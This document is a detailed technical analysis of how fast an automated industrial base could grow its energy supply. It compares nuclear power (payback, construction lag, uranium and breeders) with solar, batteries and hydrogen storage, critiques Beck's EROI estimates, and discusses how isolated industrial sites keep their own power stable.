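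Broader estimates are several times higher. *Total Energy Investment in Nuclear Power Plants* (Rombough and Koen, 1975) estimates that building a plant takes 4,100 gigawatt-hours of energy, about seven months of its output. Li and colleagues give an energy payback time of 0.56 years for a modern 300-megawatt reactor, excluding fuel. Half a year is therefore a cautious assumption for estimating growth.

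### Enrichment and ore

Gaseous diffusion, the older and far more energy-intensive way to enrich uranium, pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are only slightly lighter and pass through only slightly faster, so the gas has to go through about 1,000 stages. Centrifuges spin the gas in cylinders, which pushes the heavier molecules outwards. This method needs only about ten stages, according to Lenzen (2008), in *Life cycle energy and greenhouse gas emissions of nuclear energy*.

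Enriching the uranium for the first core takes about 200,000 separative work units (SWU), the unit of enrichment effort. A centrifuge plant typically uses 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the core would need 10 gigawatt-hours. Diffusion uses about 2,800 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so it would need 560 gigawatt-hours and increase the whole initial investment by about 60 per cent.

Poor ore also raises the energy needed, but less than some analysts expected. At the Ranger mine in Australia, where the ore contained 0.26 per cent uranium, producing a tonne of uranium took 322 gigajoules. If energy use were inversely proportional to grade, the Rössing mine in Namibia, with ore at 0.02 per cent, would need about 4,200 gigajoules per tonne, but its reported figure is 770. Rock hardness, depth and the extraction method evidently also matter.

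### Why published estimates differ so much

Lenzen's review gives an energy payback time of 6.3 years for an ordinary reactor, with a range of 3.7 to 25.5 years. This is much longer than six weeks mainly because Lenzen, like Pearce, counts all the energy a reactor uses over its lifetime, including waste handling and 35 years of fuel, as if it were used before start-up.

Lenzen's baseline reactor needs 0.178 units of heat energy over its life for each unit of electricity it delivers. Even if all of this were upkeep, it would lower the maximum growth rate by only 18 per cent.

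Lenzen also compared dozens of earlier studies statistically and found that the enrichment method had the clearest effect on their results. Switching his baseline entirely from diffusion to centrifuges cuts lifetime energy use by about 40 per cent. Using ore containing 0.01 per cent uranium more than doubles it.

The estimate also depends on the accounting method. Process analysis adds up the energy used in each known step and tends to leave out small suppliers and services. Input-output analysis traces spending through the whole economy, so it includes more of them. For the same two Belgian reactors, the two methods gave results that differed by a factor of three, excluding fuel. A cruder method multiplies the total cost of a plant by the average energy used per unit of money in the national economy. Weissbach objects that this treats licensing and administration as if they used as much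 energy per unit of money as steelmaking. His objection is particularly strong for an automated industry, which might have no licensing. But that industry would still need design and testing, which process analysis often misses.

Some of the highest payback estimates rest on poor data about mining. Pearce used estimates by Storm van Leeuwen. The World Nuclear Association reports that Storm van Leeuwen's model implies the Rössing uranium mine consumes 69 petajoules a year, but the mine reports consuming about one.

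Estimates of EROI also vary with the assumed lifetime. Weissbach gets 75 for a reactor that runs for 60 years at a capacity factor of 91 per cent. *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores* (2021) lowers this to 44 by assuming 40 years at 80 per cent, but it reduces only the electricity and not the fuel needed to produce it. Reducing the fuel and maintenance as well gives about 65.

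Weissbach's finding that nuclear power returns about ten times as much energy as solar is out of date. He used an energy payback time of about six years for solar plants in Germany, where a current plant takes 1.3 years to return the energy invested in it. Over 30 years, a current solar plant without storage returns about 23 times the energy invested if it is in Germany and 43 times if it is in South Africa, compared with about 70 times for nuclear power.

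### Construction lag

With a half-year payback, full reinvestment and no lag, nuclear capacity could double in about four months. But the steel, concrete and heavy components for a reactor are made years before it starts. The table gives the doubling time in months for different average lags, calculated with the growth formula.

| Average lag | Six-week payback | Half-year payback |
|---|---|---|
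| None | 1 | 4 |
| 1 year | 5 | 10 |
| 3 years | 11 | 17 |
| 5 years | 15 | 24 |

With a three-year lag, the large uncertainty about payback time changes the doubling time only from 11 to 17 months, because the lag accounts for most of it in both cases. An average lag of three years corresponds roughly to a six-year project that uses energy at an even rate, but the doubling time for such a project is about 19 months, because the energy spent earliest slows growth the most.

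Six years was the average construction time for Chinese reactors between 2012 and 2021, compared with about nine years worldwide (New Kerala, 2026). The next table gives the time from first concrete to first grid connection for individual reactors. The Chinese figure in the table comes from the World Nuclear Association, and the others come from public reactor records.

| Reactor | Country | Connected | Construction time |
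|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Japan | 1996 | 3.2 years |
| Zhangzhou 2 | China | 2025 | 5.2 years |
| Shin Hanul 1 | South Korea | 2022 | 9.9 years |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | 2023 | 10.1 years |
| Olkiluoto 3 | Finland | 2022 | 16.6 years |
| Flamanville 3 | France | 2024 | 17.0 years |

South Korea built several earlier reactors in four to five years, so the longer construction times are not a physical limit. The American, Finnish and French reactors were among the first of their designs, and their builders had to redo much of the work. China builds standard designs in series with experienced crews. Automated builders could presumably do the same and work around the clock, but concrete would still need time to harden, and large vessels would need slow welding, heat treatment and inspection.

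Even China's nuclear fleet grows far more slowly than the energy limit allows. It has 64 gigawatts in operation and about 42 under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. If China finishes all of these in six years and closes no reactors, its capacity will be growing at a rate that doubles it about every eight years.

### Uranium for the first cores

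A growing fleet needs extra uranium because each new reactor starts with a full core, whereas a running reactor replaces only part of its core at a time. The first core of a one-gigawatt reactor takes about 356 tonnes of natural uranium, and each later year takes about 195. The figure for the first core follows from the uranium-235 balance:

natural uranium per tonne of fuel = (2.3 − 0.25) ÷ (0.71 − 0.25) ≈ 4.45

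The numbers are the percentages of uranium-235 in the fuel (2.3), in natural uranium (0.71) and in the depleted uranium left over (0.25).

If the world's 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity began doubling every 17 months, reactors would need about 190,000 tonnes of uranium in the first year for first cores and refuelling. Mines now produce roughly 60,000 tonnes a year. The reactors would also need about 110 million separative work units (SWU) of enrichment, well beyond what the world's enrichment plants can supply. Mining and enrichment capacity would then have to double every 17 months too, but new uranium mines have often taken ten years or more to open.

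If the reactor fleet doubled every 17 months, known uranium would soon run out. Identified resources come to about 8 million tonnes, enough to fuel the present fleet for about a century. Lenzen's review put known reserves at 4.7 million tonnes, and the figure has since risen, partly through exploration and partly because it now includes ore that costs more to mine. At any point in its growth, the fleet would have used about 760 tonnes of uranium for each gigawatt running at the time. The 8 million tonnes would therefore be gone when the fleet reached about 10,500 gigawatts, enough to generate two and a half times as much electricity as the world does now. That would take less than seven years starting from today's fleet, or about 19 years starting from a single one-gigawatt reactor.

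Seawater contains about 3 milligrams of uranium per tonne, or roughly 4 billion tonnes in total. Researchers have extracted small amounts, but no one does so commercially.

### Breeder reactors

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it consumes. Some of its neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which it can split in place of uranium-235. Breeders could get many times more energy from each tonne of uranium, but each new one needs several tonnes of plutonium to start. If the plutonium comes only from existing breeders, the fleet's growth rate is:

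g = (B − 1) × c ÷ M

B is the breeding ratio, the amount of fissile fuel (fuel that ordinary neutrons can split) made for each unit consumed. One reactor consumes an amount c of fissile fuel each year, and its fuel cycle holds a total amount M, including fuel that is cooling or being reprocessed.

A one-gigawatt breeder that consumes 0.8 tonnes of fissile material a year, ties up 5 tonnes and has a breeding ratio of 1.2 produces a surplus of 0.16 tonnes a year. A fleet of such reactors could therefore grow by 3.2 per cent a year, doubling in about 22 years. With a breeding ratio of 1.4 and only 4 tonnes tied up per reactor, the fleet would still take almost nine years to double. Faster construction or a shorter energy payback would not shorten either doubling time.

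Enriched uranium could start breeders without waiting for plutonium. Each gigawatt would need perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of natural uranium, three to six times as much as an ordinary first core, but afterwards the reactor could run on depleted uranium. The 8 million tonnes could start 4,000 to 8,000 gigawatts of breeders. An industry would also need reprocessing plants for intensely radioactive fuel. There is little experience of building breeders quickly. India began its prototype fast breeder in 2004, and the World Nuclear Association still listed it as under construction in September 2026.

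### What the base would have to make

A self-sufficient nuclear base would need several industries that few countries have, including heavy forging. The pressure vessel of a large reactor weighs several hundred tonnes, and its largest parts start as steel ingots of up to about 600 tonnes, which only a handful of works can forge. Builders can also weld vessels from smaller pieces, but neutrons make steel brittle, so each extra weld near the core needs inspection.

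The fuel tubes need zirconium because it absorbs few neutrons and resists corrosion in hot water. Zirconium ore also contains hafnium, a chemically similar metal that absorbs neutrons strongly, so a special plant has to remove nearly all of it. Smith and colleagues estimate that each tonne of fuel needs about 230 kilograms of zirconium alloy, or 18 tonnes for the first core. They estimate that making the alloy takes 1,610 megajoules per kilogram, about 19 times as much as aluminium, but the quantity is too small to affect the energy payback time much.

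Centrifuges need light, strong rotors that spin in a vacuum at very high speed for years. If the reactor fleet doubled every 17 months, each gigawatt in operation would need about 200,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, or the output of a few thousand commercial centrifuges.

Control and cooling systems have to keep working after the reactor stops. Immediately after shutdown, radioactive decay still produces about 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat, or nearly 200 megawatts in a one-gigawatt plant. If cooling fails for too long, the fuel melts. A base without people could perhaps omit some structures that protect the public, but it would still lose the reactor in a meltdown, and radiation could damage the electronics of any robots sent to repair it.

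### Small and factory-built reactors

Small modular reactors, usually rated at up to 300 megawatts, could shorten the lag because a factory would make the main parts while robots or workers prepared the site. Their smaller reactor vessels also need smaller forgings, and a production line could improve with each unit.

So far, small reactors have not been quicker to build than large ones. China began building its 125-megawatt Linglong One in July 2021, and New Kerala reported in June 2026 that work was still under way, almost five years later. That is close to the total construction time of the much larger Zhangzhou 2. China's earlier small plant with gas-cooled reactors took nine years to reach the grid. Both are the first of their kind, so their construction times are weak evidence of how fast a factory could deliver the hundredth unit. In Canada, work began in 2025 on the first BWRX-300,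 the 300-megawatt design that Li and colleagues model. The World Nuclear Association expects the first sizeable fleet of small reactors to start construction between 2031 and 2040.

Fuel is another obstacle for some designs. The BWRX-300 uses ordinary fuel, but many novel small reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235. Producing a kilogram of HALEU enriched to just under 20 per cent takes about 42 kilograms of natural uranium and 41 separative work units (SWU), compared with 4.4 kilograms and 2.5 SWU per kilogram of fuel for an ordinary first core. Russia has been the only large commercial supplier of HALEU. The American company Centrus had delivered about 900 kilograms by mid-2025, but a single first core can need many tonnes.

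### Slow growth or fast growth

Nuclear power suits an industrial base that grows slowly. At 5 per cent growth a year, building new reactors and replacing old ones would take only about 3 per cent of the fleet's output, assuming that each reactor starts up three years after the energy to build it is used and generates that much energy in half a year. A base that started with one gigawatt and had sole use of all 8 million tonnes of uranium could grow at 5 per cent a year for about 150 years.

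The case against nuclear power for fast growth is that large plants take too long to build, however quickly they then generate the energy used to build them. Factory-built reactors could best address this. If they cut the average lag to one year, capacity could double in about ten months. That is roughly as fast as solar power at a sunny site with a half-year lag, and nuclear power would not need extra energy for overnight storage. The energy balance allows this growth rate. But Japan's 3.2 years is among the shortest construction times for any large reactor, and the one-year average would have to include the time needed to make forgings and fuel as well as work on the site.

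The supply chain would also have to grow at the same pace, and much of it works only on a large scale. A nuclear industry needs a mine, a conversion plant, thousands of centrifuges and a heavy forge before its first new reactor can start, whereas a solar industry can grow in small steps. A base designed to grow quickly would probably do better to begin with solar power and add reactors later, when steady output mattered more than fast growth.

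## Running industry on solar and wind power

An industry that runs on solar power has to store energy for the night, stop work until morning, or do some of each. Storage takes energy to build and loses some of the energy it stores, while factories that sit idle at night produce less for the energy spent building them.

### A constant gigawatt from solar panels

A group of factories that draws a constant gigawatt (GW) uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. If solar panels are their only source of power, the factories need 4 GW of panels, because each gigawatt produces 6 GWh a day at a capacity factor of 25 per cent. Reaching 25 per cent requires a desert site and mountings that turn with the sun. An average large plant in South Africa reaches about 21 per cent.

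If the panels produce nothing for 14 hours, storage has to deliver 14 GWh every night. Some energy is lost on the way in and out, and extra panels have to make up for it:

panel capacity = (daytime use + night-time use ÷ round-trip efficiency) ÷ (24 hours × capacity factor)

Round-trip efficiency is the share of the energy put into a store that comes back out. With lithium-ion batteries at 90 per cent, the panels need a capacity of (10 + 14 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 6, or about 4.3 GW. With hydrogen at 41 per cent, they would need about 7.4 GW.

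Practical designs are somewhat larger, because output is weak around dawn and dusk and batteries lose capacity as they age. According to *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy think tank Ember, supplying a steady kilowatt throughout an average day in Las Vegas takes 5 kilowatts of fixed panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries. A plant in Abu Dhabi due to start in 2027 will use 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant gigawatt.

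Adding more solar panels cannot replace batteries. *Harnessing the Sun*, an online atlas, models a constant load in 5,000 regions worldwide. Without storage, even twenty times the basic panel capacity never covers more than about 47 per cent of the load.

### Clouds, winter and latitude

Storage sized for one night cannot supply the factories through a run of cloudy days. If thick cloud cuts output by 70 per cent for five days, the 4.3 GW of panels produce about 8 GWh a day instead of 26. The total shortfall is about 80 GWh, almost six times what the night store holds. Overbuilding, or installing more panels than average demand requires, could also cover the shortfall, but it would take about 14 GW of panels, and most of their output would go to waste in fine weather.

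Winter is a bigger problem than cloud at high latitudes. Beck notes that in Central Europe the best month can yield five times as much solar electricity as the worst. A kilowatt of panels there produces only about 1 kilowatt-hour a day in December, so supplying the constant gigawatt would take about 25 GW of panels, six times as much as in the desert. Over the year, about 70 per cent of their output would go unused. Building the panels would take as much energy as the factories consume in 3.7 years.

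Near the equator, the main gap in solar supply is at night, and batteries can fill it. According to the atlas, solar panels and batteries between the tropics can supply a constant load 95 to 99 per cent of the time without much difficulty. TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember* reports 99 per cent for Muscat in Oman, with 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt of load. Ember chose that battery size because mid-latitude winter nights last about 15 hours, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365*.

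In the atlas, going from 95 to 99 per cent raises the cost of electricity by about a fifth, and going from 99 to 100 per cent can cost three or four times as much again. Most designs therefore use a fuel-burning generator to cover the rarest gaps. Brown (2026), in *Solar and batteries can power the world*, calculates that solar panels and batteries could supply 90 per cent of electricity for 80 per cent of the world's people at under 80 euros per megawatt-hour, including a fuel backup and assuming 2030 costs. In many tropical places, a factory that could tolerate 18 days of stoppages a year could do without the generator.

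Existing grids are far from running on solar power around the clock. In the first half of 2026, solar power and batteries met an average of 10 per cent of Bulgaria's demand between 7 pm and 7 am, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). Ember still sees a need for wind and other sources alongside batteries.

Wind turbines help most where winters are dark, because wind is usually stronger in winter. But very low winds can last up to a week in some winters and up to four weeks in about one summer in ten, according to the Royal Society's briefing *Large-scale electricity storage* (2023). Wind output also varies from decade to decade, so the briefing recommends storing some energy for many years. A fast-growing industry has less reason to do that, since it could accept slower growth in a year of poor wind.

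### The energy cost of storage

The table compares five ways to store energy. The third column gives the kilowatt-hours needed to build one kilowatt-hour of storage capacity.

| Storage | Round-trip efficiency | Energy to build | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | 80–90% | 300–620 (primary energy, cells only) | 12–15 years |
| Iron-air batteries, minimal design | about 55% | about 4 | 1 year |
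| Pumped hydropower | 75–80% | 30–100 | 50–100 years |
| Hot bricks or sand, used as heat | 90–95% | 2–6 | 20–40 years |
| Hydrogen in salt caverns | 35–41% | about 1, plus electrolysers and turbines | Decades, but about 10 years for electrolysers |

The lithium-ion range comes from *Comparative life cycle assessment of lithium-ion, sodium-ion, and solid-state battery cells* (Degen, Mitterfellner and Kampker, 2024), which combined teardowns of car batteries with data from a battery factory. The lowest figure, 296 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of capacity, is for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which contain no nickel or cobalt and are the usual choice for large stationary batteries. At that figure, a 14 GWh store takes about 4,100 GWh to build, or 170 days of the factories' energy consumption. Building the 4.3 GW of panels takes about 230 days of consumption.

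If half the primary energy in the battery figure was fuel for power stations, counting the delivered electricity instead of that fuel would reduce the figure by about a third. Including containers, cooling and inverters would increase it, and better data on graphite, which forms one of the two electrodes, might increase it too. Ihlbrock, Sehnal and colleagues (2025), in *Future energy demand for automotive and stationary lithium- and sodium-ion battery production*, argue that earlier studies greatly underestimated the emissions from making graphite.

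Iron-air batteries could take far less energy to build. They charge by turning iron oxide into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust in air. A minimal design, built to last one year of daily use, would take about 3.8 megajoules per megajoule of capacity. For the night store:

14 GWh × 3.8 = 53 GWh, and 53 GWh ÷ 24 GWh a day = 2.2 days of consumption

More than a third of the energy needed to make the battery is electricity for the first charge, which turns the ore into metal, and about a fifth is for nickel electrodes. Mining the ore takes hardly any energy. Even if the battery were replaced every year, making it would use the equivalent of 2.2 days of consumption per year, compared with about 12 for LFP cells that last 15 years.

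Nobody has built the proposed overnight iron-air battery. The first commercial iron-air batteries discharge over about 100 hours. Discharging the same capacity in a single night would take about seven times as much power, and therefore more electrode area. Researchers have run the proposed catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year.

Because iron-air storage is only 55 per cent efficient, the factories need 5.9 GW of panels, 1.9 GW more than they would with lossless storage. Building the extra panels takes as much energy as the factories use in about 100 days, almost fifty times as much as building the battery. In total, iron-air storage adds about 105 days of consumption and lithium-ion storage about 185. The gap would be far wider if panels took much less energy to make.

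Pumped hydropower stores energy by pumping water uphill and recovers it by running the water back down through turbines. Delivering 14 GWh with a drop of 300 metres takes about 19 million tonnes of water in the upper reservoir. It works very well where there are mountains and water, but few deserts have both.

A factory that needs heat can store it more easily than electricity. Electric heaters warm bricks or sand during the day, and at night air blown through the hot material carries the heat to the process. This method suits alumina refining, drying and parts of cement making. It is a poor way to store electricity, because a turbine would turn less than half of the heat back into power.

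Hydrogen has the opposite strengths to batteries. The Royal Society (2023) estimates that making hydrogen loses about 26 per cent of the electricity used, and turning it back into electricity loses 45 per cent of the rest, leaving 41 per cent. But a salt cavern takes little energy to build, and the turbines and electrolysers cost the same whether the store lasts a day or a month. Hydrogen is therefore a good way to cover rare, long gaps in supply, but too wasteful for nightly use.

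Building enough LFP batteries to cover the 80 GWh shortfall over the five cloudy days would take as much energy as the factories consume in 2.7 years. Building extra panels instead would take about 1.5 years' worth, and a one-gigawatt hydrogen turbine plant about 23 days' worth. If such weather came five times a year, the panels and electrolysers to make the hydrogen would add about 27 days' worth. The roughly 4,400 tonnes of stored hydrogen would fit in one large salt cavern.

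### Letting production follow the sun

Many industrial machines can stop at night. Ore crushers and grinding mills can build up stockpiles during the day. Electrolysers can change their output within seconds or minutes, although some types need a minimum load to keep hydrogen and oxygen from mixing. An electric arc furnace melts steel in batches that take about an hour and can sit idle between them.

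Hydrogen steelmaking would be well suited to solar power. Electrolysis uses about 2.8 of the 3.6 megawatt-hours needed for a tonne of liquid steel. A steelworks with an average load of one gigawatt could make all its hydrogen by day and store about 210 tonnes for the night. It would then need about 3 gigawatt-hours of batteries instead of 14, and would not need turbines to turn the hydrogen back into electricity.

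Other equipment is damaged if it stops. A glass furnace holds molten glass for years at a time, and cooling can crack its lining. A power failure in a polysilicon plant can crack the hot rods, which ruins several days' growth. A 13-minute power cut at a memory-chip complex in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for weeks in 2019.

Aluminium smelting cells begin to freeze within hours of losing power. In December 2016 a transmission fault cut power to the Portland smelter in Australia for about five hours. Metal solidified in many of the cells, output fell to about a third of capacity, and the restart took months.

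Smelters can still vary their power within limits. In Essen, Germany, the aluminium producer TRIMET fitted 120 cells with heat exchangers that control how fast the cells lose heat, so it can raise or lower their power by about 25 per cent. A smelter that ran at 75 per cent of normal power for 14 hours a day and 125 per cent for the other ten would need a quarter less storage and lose only 4 per cent of its output.

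In 2024, New Zealand's Tiwai Point smelter cut its electricity demand by about a third because the lakes that feed the country's hydropower were low. It shut down cells in a planned sequence over weeks, which is too slow to help an industry through a single night but can help it through a season of low generation.

Leaving equipment idle also increases the energy needed to build a factory. At a capacity factor of 25 per cent, a factory that runs only on solar power as it is generated works the equivalent of six hours a day at full power, so it needs up to four times as much machinery for the same output. It also takes longer to recover the energy used to make each machine. An electrolyser that took 200 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity to make uses that much electricity in eight days if it runs constantly, but in 33 days if it runs only on solar power.

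Whether a solar-powered factory should add batteries to run at night or more machinery to run by day depends on how much energy it takes to make the machinery. Making enough LFP cells to keep one kilowatt of equipment running through the night takes about 4,100 kilowatt-hours, and making the extra panels takes another 300. Three more kilowatts of equipment could do the same work by day. Adding the equipment takes less energy if making it requires less than about 1,500 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt, which is what it would consume in two months at full power. With iron-air batteries, the threshold would be about five weeks of consumption. Electrolysers are far below both thresholds, so adding more of them takes less energy than adding either type of battery.

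A data centre could pause its work every night, but it would then need up to four times as many chips to do the same amount of work, and chips are among the hardest products for a self-expanding industry to make.

### Beck's estimates for firm supply

Beck published a much less favourable assessment in July 2026. He calculates the EROI of solar power in Central Europe as part of a system with 80 per cent wind and 20 per cent solar. The University of Oxford's *Large-scale Electricity Storage* (2023) uses the same mix for Britain because that mix wastes the least electricity. Beck counts replacements, grid reinforcement and the equipment that keeps the grid's frequency stable, then adds different kinds of firming.

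| System | EROI |
|---|---|
| No firming | 10.7–16.0 |
| Batteries, 1 hour | 7.1–12.5 |
| Batteries, 4 hours | 3.3–7.6 |
| Batteries, 24 hours | 0.7–2.3 |
| Seasonal hydrogen | 3.4–7.7 |
| Seasonal hydrogen and 1 hour of batteries | 2.9–6.8 |
| Backup from pipeline gas | 1.2–2.6 |
| Backup from liquefied gas | 1.0–2.2 |

Beck calls these values optimistic because he assumes ideal sites, no wasted output and no energy used for the hydrogen equipment. He cites estimates that a modern industrial society needs an EROI of about 7 to 10 and concludes that a reliable low-carbon system needs nuclear power or hydropower.

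The threshold matters less for an automated industry. By Beck's formula, a steady system with an EROI of 5 uses a fifth of its output to maintain its energy supply. People need part of the rest for health care and education, but an automated industry could use nearly all of it for growth.

Beck's 24-hour battery is also much larger than its name suggests. It holds 24 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt of panel rating, but a kilowatt of panels in Central Europe produces only about 3 kilowatt-hours a day, so the battery stores about a week of output. Beck describes it as daily balancing and does not count its ability to cover cloudy spells. A battery for a 14-hour night would need about 1.8 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels. With that size, his formula for rooftop panels gives an EROI of about 6 to 11.

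Some of the remaining range comes from the batteries' embodied energy, which Beck assumes is 300 to 700 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. The lower value matches Degen and colleagues' figure for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, while the upper value is higher than their figure for any lithium-ion cell in the study. Beck lists their paper as a study of stationary storage, but it covers car batteries.

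The hydrogen estimate depends on how many extra wind turbines and panels the system needs. Beck's formula is:

extra capacity = stored share × reserve factor ÷ (round-trip efficiency × refill share)

The stored share is the part of annual demand met by hydrogen. With a stored share of 15 per cent, a reserve factor of 1.25, an efficiency of 35 per cent and a refill share of 50 per cent, the system needs 107 per cent more capacity.

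The Royal Society briefing gives a much lower figure of 30 per cent extra generation, based on hour-by-hour modelling of 37 years of weather. In its model, 740 terawatt-hours (TWh) of wind and solar power a year meet a demand of 570 TWh. Hydrogen storage supplies 85 TWh of that demand, which is again 15 per cent. An energy balance supports the 30 per cent figure. At 41 per cent efficiency, returning 85 TWh from storage takes about 210 TWh of electricity, and the turbines and panels meet the other 485 TWh of demand directly. Together these use 695 TWh, which leaves 45 TWh unused.

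Beck's figure is higher mainly for two reasons. He divides by the refill share, which doubles the result, and he does not subtract the demand met by hydrogen from the amount the original turbines and panels must supply. With 30 per cent more capacity, his EROI for the 15 per cent case rises from 5.1–7.7 to 8.2–12.3. Including electrolysers and turbines would probably lower these values by less than a tenth.

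His cases in which storage supplies 25 to 30 per cent of demand also seem to overstate what Britain would need. He supports the upper end by comparing a store of more than 100 TWh with present British demand. But the Royal Society sized its store for about twice that demand and measured it by the heat content of the hydrogen. Converted to electricity, the store's 123 TWh would cover about 12 per cent of the assumed annual demand.

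The values for gas are low because Beck counts all the energy in the fuel as an investment. If gas supplied 15 per cent of the electricity and Beck counted only the energy used to build the plants and deliver the fuel, the EROI would be about 5 to 7.5.

The argument over firmed supply began before Beck's paper. In a 2013 comparison, Weissbach estimated that solar power in Germany had an energy return on investment (EROI) of about 4, or 1.6 with storage. Both estimates are based on outdated figures for solar plants.

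### A growing industry in a sunny place

Location changes Beck's result more than any single correction to his method. He notes that panels in deserts such as those of California and Saudi Arabia yield 1,800 to 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt of capacity, well above Central European yields. Solar output in these deserts also falls much less in winter, so an industry there could largely avoid seasonal storage. With his embodied energies for a large solar plant, a yield of 1,900 kilowatt-hours and a battery for a 14-hour night, the EROI is about 7 to 13, before battery losses of about 6 per cent.

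Replacing worn-out batteries is a small burden for a growing industry, as is replacing reactor fuel. Beck counts 2 to 2.5 sets of batteries for each panel over 30 years, which suits a fleet of constant size. But even an industry that doubled only every three years would be 32 times its original size when its first batteries wore out after 15 years, so the first set is the one that limits growth.

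The table applies this to the constant gigawatt at a site with a capacity factor of 25 per cent. The doubling times exclude the factories and assume a half-year lag, with all output going into building more of the same energy supply.

| Supply | Energy to build, in days of output | Payback time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels only, with production following the sun | 215 | 0.6 years | 8 months |
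| Panels and iron-air batteries | 320 | 0.9 years | 11 months |
| Panels and LFP batteries | 400 | 1.1 years | 13 months |
| Panels, LFP batteries and hydrogen backup for cloudy weeks | 450 | 1.2 years | 14 months |

Running machinery only when the sun shines gives the fastest growth in energy supply, but the industry then has to build more machinery for the same output. The industry would probably grow faster by mixing approaches than by applying any single row of the table throughout. Electrolysers, crushers and arc furnaces could run only by day, while batteries kept the smelters, polysilicon plants and computers running through the night.

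## Industrial sites that run on their own power

An industrial site can have enough generators and storage to meet its demand all year and still lose power within a second when one generator fails. On a public grid, hundreds of other power stations make up for the loss, but an isolated site has to do so with its own equipment.

Many industrial sites already run on their own power. Some have a captive power plant, which an industrial user owns or contracts mainly for its own use. Others use islanded microgrids, which are local electricity networks that operate without a connection to a larger grid. Many captive plants are also connected to the grid, so they are weaker evidence that industry can run without it.

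### What a grid provides besides energy

Power networks carry alternating current, usually at 50 or 60 cycles a second (hertz). In a conventional power station, a heavy rotor turns in step with the current. When demand exceeds supply, the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. The rotors' inertia slows the fall, which gives the controls time to raise output. The frequency at first falls at this rate:

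rate of fall (hertz per second) = normal frequency × power shortfall ÷ (2 × H × capacity of the running generators)

H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning rotors could supply the generators' full output, often about five.

Suppose a steelworks draws 150 megawatts from four 50-megawatt gas turbines, and one of them fails. The other three can carry the whole load, but gas turbines usually take several seconds to raise their output that much. Meanwhile, the shortfall of 37.5 megawatts makes the frequency fall by 1.25 hertz a second. Within 0.8 seconds it drops from 50 to 49 hertz, the level at which many networks start cutting off customers. On a 300-gigawatt grid, the same loss would lower the frequency 2,000 times more slowly.

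The steelworks could respond by switching off its electrolysers automatically, or it could install a battery, which reacts in milliseconds. A battery that covers the shortfall for ten minutes while a spare engine starts needs to hold only about 6 megawatt-hours, far less than overnight storage would.

Large loads are also harder to balance on a small network. An electric arc furnace can draw 100 megawatts, and its demand can swing by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second as the arc moves. Computers that train AI models cause similar swings. At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by the AI company xAI, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which made turbine shafts wear out faster, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb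 the swings.

A site must keep running if its largest generator fails, so sites with larger generators need more spare capacity. To supply 400 megawatts with one spare, a site needs either two 400-megawatt turbines, where the spare adds 100 per cent to the capacity, or twenty-one 20-megawatt engines, where it adds 5 per cent.

One spare engine is often too few. Suppose a site needs ten engines at a time, and each is available 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With one spare, the site has enough engines 90 per cent of the time. With four, it has enough 99.96 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 99.93 per cent average that Holbrook and colleagues give for the American grid. If engines take as much energy to build as a modern gas plant of the same capacity, building the four spares takes about as much energy as the site uses in nine days.

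Motors and transformers also need current to build up their magnetic fields, and the voltage sags if nothing nearby supplies it. The need is greatest when a large motor starts. One connected directly to the network draws five to seven times its normal current for several seconds. A 5-megawatt motor on an ore mill could briefly draw more than a small mine's whole power station can deliver. Electronic drives avoid the surge by raising the motor's speed gradually, but they add to the demand for power semiconductors.

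Solar panels and batteries have no rotors and feed the network through inverters. Most solar inverters are grid-following: they match a voltage already on the network and shut down if it disappears. A grid-forming inverter creates the voltage itself and holds its frequency steady. With a battery behind it, it can do this for a whole site and use software to imitate the inertia of a spinning rotor.

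Inverters are less useful in a short circuit. According to Holbrook and colleagues, engines and turbines feed five to ten times their rated current into a fault, and this surge trips ordinary circuit breakers. Inverters limit the current to 1.2 to 2 times their rating, so the breakers may not trip. One remedy is a synchronous condenser, a heavy spinning machine that burns no fuel and supplies fault current and inertia. Another is to compare the current entering and leaving each section of cable, which reveals a fault without a large surge.

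After a total blackout, most large power stations need outside electricity to restart. A coal plant has to run pumps, fans and coal mills before it generates anything, and a large gas turbine needs several megawatts to spin it up. Restarting without outside help, called a black start, therefore begins with smaller equipment. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis of American data centres, notes that some Caterpillar gas engines can black start with no extra equipment in under ten seconds. A battery with a grid-forming inverter can also do it if the operator always keeps some charge in reserve. The site then reconnects its machines in stages to avoid overloading the first generators.

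### Smelters and nickel works with their own coal plants

Weiqiao, an aluminium producer in Shandong, China, built one of the largest private power systems in industry. Its founder, Zhang Shiping, first connected a coal plant to one of his textile factories in 1999, according to *Can China Clean Up After the Aluminium King?* By 2017 the company could make 4.91 million tonnes of aluminium a year and had about 8.73 gigawatts of its own generating capacity, according to SMM's *Weiqiao Aluminum & Electricity Expands Capacity Rapidly* (2017).

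The captive plants ran at roughly 80 per cent of capacity in 2016, when thermal plants in the province averaged 59 per cent, according to Dialogue Earth. At 80 per cent, 8.73 gigawatts of capacity would produce about 61 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Portugal uses. That output would cover about five-sixths of the smelters' needs at full production, so Weiqiao probably either bought some power or ran its smelters below capacity.

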